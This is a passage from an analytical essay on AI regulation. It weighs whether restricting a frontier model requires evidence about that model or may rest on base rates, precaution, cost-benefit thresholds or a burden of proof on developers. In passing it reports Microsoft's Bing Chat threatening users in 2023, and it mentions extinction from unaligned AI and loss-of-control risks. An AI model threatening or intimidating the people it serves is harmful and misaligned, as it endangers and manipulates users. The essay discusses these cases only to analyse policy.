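The case of Charles Shonubi is harder to explain in this way. Customs officers at JFK Airport caught him in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in his digestive tract, and he had made seven earlier trips. The government wanted him sentenced for the heroin from all eight trips, so it produced data on 117 other smugglers from the same airport and period. An expert used the data to calculate a 99% probability that the earlier trips had brought in at least 2,090 grams. Another expert disputed the model's reliability. But the federal appeals court, which twice overturned a sentence that counted the earlier trips, demanded "specific evidence"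 of how much Shonubi himself had carried. The government had none, and the court ordered a sentence for the 427.4 grams.

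## The case for requiring evidence about the particular model

A regulator worried about a new AI model is often better placed than the prosecutors in Shonubi's case, because someone can test the model before its release. David Kaye is suspicious of plaintiffs who bring only a statistic. The same suspicion seems fair towards an official who could have ordered a test but relies instead on the record of other companies' models.

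Hardly anyone argues that every restriction needs evidence about the particular model. People who ask for such evidence usually draw on three texts from 2024, but those authors were mainly asking for better evidence about AI in general. Some of them have since backed rules that bind every frontier developer.

### Three demands for evidence in 2024

This case was made mainly in response to SB 1047, a California bill. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and, after an amendment, at least $100 million worth of computing. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued them if they were careless and such harm followed.

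While the bill was on the governor's desk, seventeen researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard", but they defined neither phrase. They reasoned that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good, and they saw no solid evidence behind the computing thresholds in American and European rules. They also expected much riskier models soon. They wanted an early warning system and a blueprint settling in advance which policy should follow which finding.

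On September 29, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) explained in *SB 1047 Veto Message* why he would not sign the bill. He asked whether the state should regulate models by their cost and computing power or evaluate "the system's actual risks". He objected that the bill would impose strict standards on a large model even when it did basic tasks, but could miss a small specialized model that was just as dangerous. He wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

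Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He faulted the bill for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which is a forecast about AI models in general. By his own standard, a good enough generic argument could justify a law. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a statement on the California State Senate website that any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd".

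The bluntest demand came in December 2024 from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024), an essay first published in Fortune, he wrote that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He credited the idea to leading academics. At a conference that month, he said that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias, so he should have a voice in the debate but shouldn't drive it (Fortune, 2024).

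Casado has changed his position least. In a later a16z podcast, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, he still argues for regulating harmful uses of AI instead of its development. In its plan for federal legislation, a16z says that any new law should clearly define the marginal risk it addresses.

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to oversee a study, and Bommasani was a lead writer of its report. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm, partly because the science of testing AI is immature. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". This accepts more kinds of evidence than the 2024 statement suggested, though the two don't contradict each other. By July 2025, Bommasani and many of his original co-authors were also warning that tobacco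 and fossil fuel companies had used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the disclosure law. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a response to the experts' recommendations. A year later he went beyond disclosure. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that, amid alarm over incidents with rogue AI, he told state agencies to draft safety rules that include a "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed. Critics have quoted the veto message against him. *California’s AI Contradiction*, from the free-market think tank R Street, complains that an order he signed in early 2026 imposes stringent standards without the analytical foundation he had demanded of the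 legislature.

### What Amodei would let the government block

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, gives a more exact version of the position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic released a legislative proposal with the essay in June 2026. Amodei proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could then block a model if, in light of the assessment, it presented "unacceptable risks" in one of these areas.

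Amodei says he preferred disclosure rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Anthropic had learned from its own voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements can go wrong. He warns that trivial items on the list may take up 95% of the effort, while some of the worst risks turn out to be missing from it. He changed his mind mainly because of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026), Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release.

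Under this plan, a generic argument is enough to make a company test its model, but only evidence about the model can stop its release. Amodei is less clear about what should happen when a test is inconclusive. In one sentence he says the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which suggests that an inconclusive result counts against the developer. His formal proposal requires a finding that the risks are unacceptable, which suggests the opposite. In 2025, developers could not rule out that some of their models helped novices. The government could have blocked those models under the first wording, but probably not under the second.

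Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. That accusation is a good reason to examine where the computing threshold falls and how much the tests cost a smaller rival. It is less relevant to whether the government should need evidence about a model before blocking it.

### Marginal risk is a separate demand

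Bommasani and colleagues define marginal risk as the additional risk that AI models pose compared with existing technologies such as search engines. A regulator can satisfy a demand for evidence of marginal risk without satisfying a demand for evidence about the particular model, and vice versa, though people often confuse the two.

Take the company with the untested model again, and suppose testers gave novices a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon. Of these novices, 10% succeeded with only a search engine, and 30% succeeded with one of the four dangerous earlier models. The regulator now has evidence that such models can raise a novice's chances of completing the task by 20 percentage points, but it has no test results for the new model.

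Suppose instead that testers examine the new model and find that 30% of the novices who use it succeed, as do 30% of those who use only a search engine. This time the regulator has evidence about the particular model, namely evidence that it helps novices no more than a search engine does.

Something like the second case may have happened in June 2026. Lawfare reports that the government shut down public access to Mythos over a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common in openly available models. If Anthropic was right, officials had found a real flaw in the model without showing that it made anyone less safe.

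The result also depends on the baseline. Casado compares the model with existing computer systems, but people often compare a new model with its rivals. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and applauded its broad release, according to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. By that comparison, Mythos added little. But if each of ten successive models raises the novices' success rate by three percentage points, the rate climbs from 10% to 40% even though no single model adds much. A fixed baseline, such as the search engines of a given year, avoids this problem.

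Casado's definition makes the demand harder to meet. He describes marginal risk as "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental shift in policy. Read literally, this would exclude a large increase in an old risk such as hacking. The definition by Bommasani and colleagues is more useful, because an attack that disables a hospital's computers is just as harmful whether or not the class of risk is new.

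### Arguments that prove too much

One argument for requiring evidence about the particular model is that generic arguments would have justified stopping technologies that turned out well. Search engines help people find dangerous information, they spread around the world in a few years, and criminals use them. If facts like these are enough to justify licensing an AI model, they would have justified licensing search engines in the 1990s. Few people think that would have been wise, so the generic argument must be missing something.

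Casado supports this with two false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet by 2024 far more powerful models had been in use for years "with minimal effects on the threat landscape". People also feared that deepfakes would skew that year's presidential election, but Casado had not seen a single meaningful example.

This objection applies much less to a base rate from a narrow class than to a theoretical argument about powerful technology. The argument that criminals could misuse a technology is true of search engines and nearly everything else. A finding that four of the last ten comparable models gave a novice real help with a biological weapon would not be true of search engines, and nobody found it to be true of GPT-2's predecessors.

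The comparison with other technologies can also support either side. Amodei likens frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and governments regulate all three. A company must test a new drug before selling it, even if nobody has evidence that this drug is harmful. An argument proves too much if it would also have led to a ban on aircraft, but not if it would only have led to inspections.

Casado also reasons from a base rate, since he infers from past false alarms that the current ones are probably false too. His reference class contains only two alarms, both of which he chose. A fair count would also include the warnings that came true, and since 2024 the warnings about hacking have looked much more accurate. Amodei writes that Mythos exposed very real risks to cybersecurity, and the Foundation for American Innovation, which favours light regulation, now rejects laissez-faire. But it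 took the performance of one particular model to persuade many of these people, so Casado's demand for evidence has held up better than his optimism.

### Careful and careless developers

A restriction based on the record of a class of models treats a company that spent a year building safeguards the same as one that built none. This looks unfair, and it also weakens incentives, as Enoch, Spectre and Fisher described, because a developer has less reason to pay for safeguards if the state will ban its model however well they work.

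Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law "uses proxies all the time" to decide who must comply with a rule. They argue that SB 1047 uses a poor proxy, training compute. No research shows that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to be catastrophic, and OpenAI's o1-mini, which was almost certainly too small for the bill to cover, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They would instead regulate the behavior of companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computing, including how those companies watch for insiders who might sabotage safety systems.

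This approach lets a regulator distinguish careful companies from careless ones, but not identify which models are dangerous. A careful company can build a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Anthropic's caution affected who could use the model more than what the model could do. The fairness objection is therefore strong against banning every model in a class. It is much weaker against testing every model, because a company whose safeguards work can show that in the test.

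### Who decides, and on what grounds

Generic arguments also give officials room to play favourites. If all frontier models are risky for the same reasons, those reasons can't explain why an official acted against one company and left its rivals alone. The official may have picked that company because it had criticized the government.

This worry became more concrete on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an article in the free-market newsletter Out of Control, objects that the order rested on the "non-public, unexplained concerns of a few government officials". It predicts that companies will hold back new models if such orders continue. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* describes a shift from free deployment to "an ad hoc licensing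 regime".

The best reply is that officials improvise when they have no law to apply. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* makes this point about the White House, which made an informal request concerning Mythos without specific legal authority or a concrete threshold. Out of Control reaches a similar conclusion even though it opposes licensing in the style of the US Food and Drug Administration. It wants Congress to pass a statute with clear standards and transparent procedures.

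A general rule may leave officials less discretion than a requirement for evidence about a particular model. Anyone can check whether a company's spending exceeds a published figure, but officials who need evidence about a model must decide which model to investigate and how much risk is unacceptable, and they may keep the evidence secret. The evidence requirement protects companies from favouritism only if the government must also give its reasons to someone independent. Amodei seems to recognize this, since he asks for safeguards against political favouritism as well as third-party assessment.

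### What users lose

Restrictions can also deprive people of something useful. Out of Control compares the June order to a sudden, unexplained demand that everyone stop drinking milk, and points out that millions of people were using the product. Casado credits AI with cars that drive more safely than people and systems that diagnose better than doctors. He thinks aggressive investment might be the best policy for human welfare.

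Such benefits increase the loss from a wrongful ban in the formula that compares the two possible errors. If a model is twice as useful as the regulator assumed, the harm from a wrongful release must also be twice as large to justify a ban at the same probability of danger.

But evidence about benefits is often generic too. The public hasn't used an unreleased model, so advocates of releasing it mostly infer its value from earlier models. If they may infer benefits this way, it's hard to see why the regulator may not infer harms the same way. The test of marginal risk should also be matched by a test of marginal benefit, because people who can't use a new model still have the old one and its rivals. If Sacks was right that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos, keeping Mythos from the public prevented little harm, but most users also lost little.

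The argument from benefits is strongest when the state withdraws a model people already rely on. It is weaker against a month's delay before release, though delay can also harm safety. Sacks praised GPT-5.5 as perhaps the first hacking-capable model that "defenders actually get to use".

### What they accept without evidence about the model

Most of these writers accept some measures without evidence about a particular model. Bommasani and colleagues supported transparency requirements for advanced models in the same 2024 statement that set a high standard for more committal policy. They also suggested a registry of capable models and wanted reports of harmful incidents after release. Amodei would add compulsory testing and security standards to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Even Casado thinks that export restrictions on computer chips have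 probably done the United States some good, although they apply regardless of what any particular model can do.

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that prepare for outside audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and the other requires a registry of auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would set its own standards while national and international ones were still developing, an objection more about fragmented standards than about evidence.

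Ball and Ramakrishnan think measures like these can't wait for proof of danger, because the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, may be to reduce uncertainty about the risks. A rule that takes effect only after someone has demonstrated a danger can't help discover it. Casper and colleagues go further and treat thin evidence as a reason to adopt these measures.

The strict position is especially hard to apply to training. Before training starts, there is no model to test, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Anyone who insists on model-specific evidence must either make an exception for training or leave it unrestricted. The blocking power Amodei proposes applies only to deployment, though he says governments may need more aggressive measures, perhaps relatively soon, if AI systems come to resemble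 "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes.

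## The precautionary case for acting on generic risk

Amodei and others want the state to have evidence about a model before blocking it, but they would require developers to test and report on their models even without such evidence. Advocates of precaution go further and would let a generic risk justify heavier restrictions too if the possible harm is grave enough.

The precautionary principle comes mainly from environmental policy, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two famous wordings. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, states should not put off "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage merely because the science is uncertain. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions even if nobody has fully established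 cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. One can accept the call for precautions without shifting the burden of proof.

### Three versions of the principle

The Rio wording is a *weak* precautionary principle. It rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, but a regulator who accepts it may still reject a measure for costing too much.

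The *expected loss* version gives a definite answer. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if the state does nothing, *L* the loss it would cause, *f* the fraction of the risk that a measure removes, and *C* the cost of the measure. The state should act when

*f* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis applied to an unlikely disaster. It requires an estimate of *p*, but the estimate can rest entirely on generic grounds.

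*Maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires no probabilities. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of choosing option *a* when the world turns out to be in state *s*, the regulator picks the *a* with the largest value of

min over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*).

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner uses two gambles to illustrate the appeal of maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. One gamble pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second looks wiser. But maximin can be absurdly cautious. In the encyclopedia's example, one option yields 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the favourable outcome is 99% likely.

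### Ten trillion dollars at stake

Suppose the company's untested model might contribute to an attack that would do $10 trillion in harm. Banning its release would cost $10 billion, and making the company report on its risks would cost $10 million. Assuming each measure would remove the whole risk, the ban would be worthwhile if the probability of an attack were above 1 in 1,000, and the reporting duty if it were above 1 in a million.

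Few measures remove the whole risk. A report prevents an attack only if somebody acts on it, and a ban on one model doesn't stop a rival from releasing a similar one. To justify a measure, the probability of harm must therefore exceed *C* ÷ (*f* × *L*), where *C* is the measure's cost, *f* is the fraction of the risk it removes, and *L* is the loss if the harm occurs. This threshold rises as the measure becomes less effective.

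| Share of the risk removed | The ban pays above | The reporting duty pays above |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Half | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the ban removes half the risk and the reporting duty only 1%, the ban is justified when the probability of an attack is above 1 in 500, and the reporting duty when it is above 1 in 10,000. An official who puts that probability at 1 in 1,000 should then require the report but not ban the model. The state can therefore justify a cheap measure with evidence much too weak to justify an expensive one.

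The regulator's base rate of four in ten is only part of *p*, because counting dangerous models among the last ten doesn't show how likely such a model is to lead to an attack. If only models that can help novices carry the risk, the chance that one of them leads to an attack would have to be above 1 in 200 to justify the ban, and above 1 in 4,000 to justify the reporting duty.

Sometimes a rough range is enough to justify a rule. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis for such cases. In an example from Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth adopting even if nobody can say which figures in that range are more likely. Similarly, if experts agreed only that the probability of an attack was between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100, the expected benefits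 of the reporting duty would exceed its costs across the whole range, but those of the ban would exceed its costs only in part of it.

When everyone's life is at stake, even a small risk can justify a lot of spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which US agencies typically value a life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. His baseline case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over about a decade and that spending could remove half of it. He finds it optimal in that case to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing the risk. The average across simulations with other assumptions is above 8%, although spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

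Jones counts only people already alive, so his result doesn't depend on controversial views about future generations. However, it relies on a 1% risk figure, which he calls a reasonable benchmark, while many researchers doubt anyone can estimate the risk. He also assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer, so his figures don't directly support a ban.

### Who pays for each mistake

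In 1978 the environmental economist Talbot Page argued that the two possible mistakes about a hazard have very unequal consequences. Adelman quotes his reasoning in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle*. A regulator who mistakes a catastrophic hazard for a harmless one allows a catastrophe, whereas one who mistakes a harmless product for a catastrophic one deprives society only of the product's "modest benefits". Page complained that standard statistical tests start by assuming no harm, so a shortage of data favours treating a hazard as harmless.

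This is why precaution can require much less evidence than a civil court does, where the two errors are usually about equally bad. In the $10 trillion example, wrongly releasing the model is about a thousand times as bad as wrongly banning it, so a probability of harm far below one half can justify the ban.

The two mistakes also harm different people. Adelman describes the common argument that too little regulation hurts victims and their families, while too much hurts the industry, and that it is fairer to burden the industry. But he adds that overregulation sometimes does more harm to society than underregulation.

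With AI, the precautionary case depends heavily on whether the lost benefits are modest. They are for a reporting duty, but they may not be for a ban, because users lose out as well as developers. A regulator who counts only the developer's lost profits will underestimate the losses from precaution.

### The argument for maximin

The law professor Matthew Tokson makes the maximin argument in the Lawfare essay *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He answers the claim that extinction risks from AI are too uncertain to guide policy by pointing out that governments already regulate in response to climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities. When a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and its costs and benefits are uncertain, he recommends the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He calls AI "a prime example" because most AI experts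 in one survey gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equivalent.

Tokson denies that the experts made this number up. One can split an extinction scenario into steps, such as building superhuman AI and failing to align it with human goals, then estimate the probability of each step from historical precedents and multiply the probabilities. For the last step, he looks to animals that died out because of people or invasive species. Like Freitas Groff's reference classes, these precedents are analogies rather than base rates.

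The 10% figure is a problem for the maximin argument. If it is reliable enough to act on, the regulator can use it to calculate an expected loss, which would be enormous, and doesn't need maximin. If it isn't reliable, it is weak evidence that the risk is substantial. Tokson could reply that the figure is good enough to show that the danger is real but too rough to use in a calculation. That position is reasonable, though the figure changes with the wording of the question. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5% for some wordings and 10% for others.

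In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is a general principle of international law. Together with the human right to life, they argue, it already obliges states to regulate AI's extinction risk, despite the lack of agreement on how likely extinction is. They acknowledge that the principle's exact legal content is disputed. Even if they are right, the duty to regulate might require inspections rather than a ban.

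Maximin can also, awkwardly, favour doing nothing when a precaution might fail. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that iron acetate might save. He assigns a value of −12 to the lake's death and −5 to the chemical's side effects on animals. If people add the chemical and the lake dies anyway, the total is −17. If they do nothing, the worst outcome is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing.

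Strict maximin ranks options by their worst outcomes, so it favours releasing the model over a ban that removes only half of the risk from AI. The worst outcome with the ban is a $10 trillion attack plus the $10 billion cost of the ban, while the worst outcome without it is just the attack. Making a catastrophe less likely doesn't count under this rule. A ban would have to rule it out, and to do that a state might have to stop every comparable developer in the world.

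A related rule, *minimax regret*, avoids this result. Regret is the difference between an outcome and the best outcome another choice would have produced in the same circumstances, and the regulator picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret is $10 billion for an unnecessary ban and nearly $10 trillion for releasing a model that causes a preventable attack, so the regulator chooses the ban. The regulator would make the same choice if the chance of an attack were one in a trillion, because this rule doesn't use probabilities either.

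### What waiting does to the evidence

Casper and colleagues make a more modest argument, which needs neither maximin nor an estimate of the risk. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because governments come to understand the risks through such rules.

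They reason that companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to share it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw can later help the other side in court. If the state requires no records until danger is proven, it may wait a long time for that proof.

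Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for gathering evidence. Developers would register their frontier systems, assess the risks, let independent experts do the same, and document their security measures and shutdown procedures. They would also report serious incidents. Governments would set up AI institutes and protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. When Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions in February 2025, Britain, Canada and the United States each had only one of the 15 in place, a government AI institute. They answer worries about cost by saying that leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome items, such as risk assessments.

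Much of their case comes from history. They print three unattributed quotations calling for better evidence before the government acts, and ask the reader to guess the subject of each. One is from 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, another from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from a 2024 letter about SB 1047. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regret his part in the company's campaign and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

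In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues give examples from the tobacco and oil industries. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. That year, tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one line of warning on each pack. Researchers at ExxonMobil successfully modelled future global warming, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

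Tobacco and fossil fuel companies hid or disputed evidence that already existed. That is a strong reason to make AI developers disclose what they know, but a weaker one to restrict them when nobody has the evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also cases where the warnings turned out to be right. Gardiner cited genetically modified crops as a good case for precaution, and the philosopher Jon Elster made a maximin argument about nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look "badly out of date". Bommasani and colleagues themselves say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies.

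The argument for acting before anyone observes harm rests on examples from other technologies. For instance, nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. But that prediction relies on well-tested physics, and there is no comparable theory of what a frontier model will do.

Bommasani and colleagues' history of the internet is more relevant. The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the connected machines, and within a day it had compromised between 5% and 10% of them. Researchers already knew about the underlying weaknesses, but policymakers dealt with individual incidents until the insecure design was too widespread to replace. Waiting can therefore mean losing the chance to fix a problem while it is still easy to fix. Bommasani and colleagues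 say they are uncertain whether the most extreme warnings about AI are right, but that if they are, the consequences of inaction now would be extremely serious.

Demanding precise evidence can also tempt regulators to pretend they have it. In *Known Unknowns*, Lytton studies the water that farmers use on leafy greens. Contaminated water is a known cause of food poisoning, but nobody has been able to measure the risk from any given source. Congress still demanded specific, science-based rules, and officials published standards that the science didn't support. Lytton recommends favoring measures that both reduce harm and produce new information. Compulsory testing of AI models would do both if developers fixed the problems it revealed.

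### Restriction has risks too

The best-known objection to precaution comes from Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). He calls weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, "unobjectionable and important", but criticizes the strong view that a possible risk to health, safety or the environment requires regulation even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He argues that this view forbids every option, including doing nothing. Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs but deprive others of drugs that would have saved them. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal.

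Regulatory costs can cause deaths by making people poorer, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites one careful study estimating that every $15 million of such costs leads to one death. At that rate, the $10 billion ban would cause about 670 deaths. He stresses that such estimates are disputed, but if speculative risks justify regulation, this one should count against it.

Restricting frontier AI has risks of this kind. A ban may delay medical discoveries or let a less careful developer take the lead, so anyone who argues for precaution still has to explain which choice is safer.

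The objection is much weaker against the expected loss version, which already counts the harm a restriction does as part of its cost. In the $10 trillion example, even 670 deaths at $10 million each would add only $6.7 billion to the cost of the ban. If the ban removed the whole risk, its threshold would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 600. Sunstein himself suggests a similar reform of the principle, in which regulators pay careful attention to unlikely catastrophes while weighing the risks on every side.

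A precautionary regulator risks paralysis only when both choices could lead to a catastrophe. If stopping a careful company means that a reckless one builds the same model a few months later, the worst case may be equally bad either way. The regulator then needs at least a rough view of which choice is more dangerous.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If the possible loss is large enough, the expected loss formula seems to justify almost any precaution. At $10 million per life, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A $10 billion ban would break even if it lowered the chance of them all dying by 1 in 340,000. Hardly anyone can prove that a new technology's risk is smaller than that, so the same reasoning could justify banning a great many inventions.

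The usual reply is that a threat must be plausible before it counts. The philosopher David Resnik, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, requires scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as precedent or coherence with what is already known. This standard would rule out a purely imaginary disaster but not the threat from a model whose predecessors helped novices in tests. Calling a threat implausible seems close to giving it a low probability, which is a problem for anyone who says that probabilities are unknown. But people can often tell that a threat is far-fetched even if they can't put a number on a serious one.

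A ban could also cause extinction, for example by putting a reckless developer in the lead. If a 1 in 340,000 chance of preventing extinction can justify a ban, the same chance of causing it can rule the ban out. A regulator therefore needs evidence that the ban reduces total risk before using the formula.

Precaution also has a practical limit. Sunstein imagines a society facing as many as 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spends a great deal to eliminate even one, it may have nothing left for other hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, and 90% likely.

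A regulator can be cautious without being extreme. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability while still counting the good ones. In one of her examples, a cautious person replaces the probability of the better outcome with its square. Without a ban, the probability of avoiding the attack is 1 − *p*, so the attack gets a weight of 1 − (1 − *p*)², or about 2*p* when *p* is small. If the ban removes the whole risk, it becomes worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above roughly 1 in 2,000, instead of 1 in 1,000. This lower threshold still wouldn't justify banning a model over a one-in-a-billion risk. Buchak favors caution because climate policy risks the lives of future people whose attitudes to risk nobody knows. Regulators likewise know little about the risk attitudes of the strangers whom a dangerous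 model might harm.

### Gardiner's conditions

Gardiner doesn't recommend maximin for every decision. Adapting an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, he reserves it for cases that meet four conditions:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the decision-makers care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the rejected options could have unacceptable results;
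- the threats are realistic.

An attack that kills millions would clearly be unacceptable, so frontier AI easily meets the condition about unacceptable results. The threat is also realistic enough to take seriously, because developers have been unable to rule out that their models help novices. Extinction is more controversial, but many people who know the technology best consider it possible.

The regulator mostly lacks reliable probabilities, since it doesn't know how often a dangerous model leads to an attack. It may not even be able to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, because that requires a list of possible outcomes. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), nobody can fully list the harmful events that frontier AI might cause, so the regulator may be unable to describe the worst case of each option and compare them.

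The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein thinks that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety, which most people care about a great deal. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead reads the condition to mean that some outcomes are so terrible that no gain could outweigh them. That is plausible if the gain is a more convenient office assistant, but less so if it is a cure for a disease that kills millions, because people would also die without the cure.

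A reporting duty or a short delay for testing requires giving up very little, so it comes much closer to meeting the condition. But then maximin is hardly needed, since nearly any sensible rule favours a precaution against disaster that sacrifices so little. Sunstein mentions a standard objection that the argument for maximin is trivial in such cases.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, though attractive under certain conditions. His 2024 essay is still critical, but it concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn". His examples include AI. For the company's untested model, learning might take only a few weeks of testing. Delaying the release for those weeks is much easier to defend than banning the model, but it does not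 settle what should happen if the tests are inconclusive.

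## The case for making developers prove safety

Suppose the company delays its release for a few weeks to test the model, and the results are inconclusive. A precautionary regulator would have to ask again how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. A rule about the burden of proof seems to produce a decision without an answer to either question. It determines who must provide the evidence and who loses if there isn't enough, not how risky the model is.

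Tests of a model's risk are sometimes inconclusive. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its voluntary safety policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in its work on biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. When the evidence is this unclear, the side with the burden of proof loses.

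### A presumption the developer can rebut

On this view, the base rate supports only a rebuttable presumption that the new model is dangerous. Once the regulator shows that the model belongs to a class in which four of the last ten models helped novices, the law treats it as dangerous until the developer rebuts the presumption with evidence about the model itself. In *Sindell*, the California Supreme Court similarly let a drug company escape liability by proving that it hadn't made the pills. The prisoner whom the prosecutor picks at random from the yard has no comparable way to clear himself, so a presumption against him would be much harder to defend.

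*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes a legal presumption for AI models that derive mainly from a model a court has already found unlawful. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, this would shift the burden of production to the developer, who would have to produce evidence of a clean lineage. The paper argues that shifting the heavier burden of persuasion would also be justified, by analogy with a patent rule under which an accused infringer may have to prove that it used a different manufacturing process.

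The company with the inconclusive tests would lose if it had the burden of persuasion. If it had only a burden of production, a serious test report might be enough to make the regulator prove its case, and the company would probably win.

### Why the developer should bring the evidence

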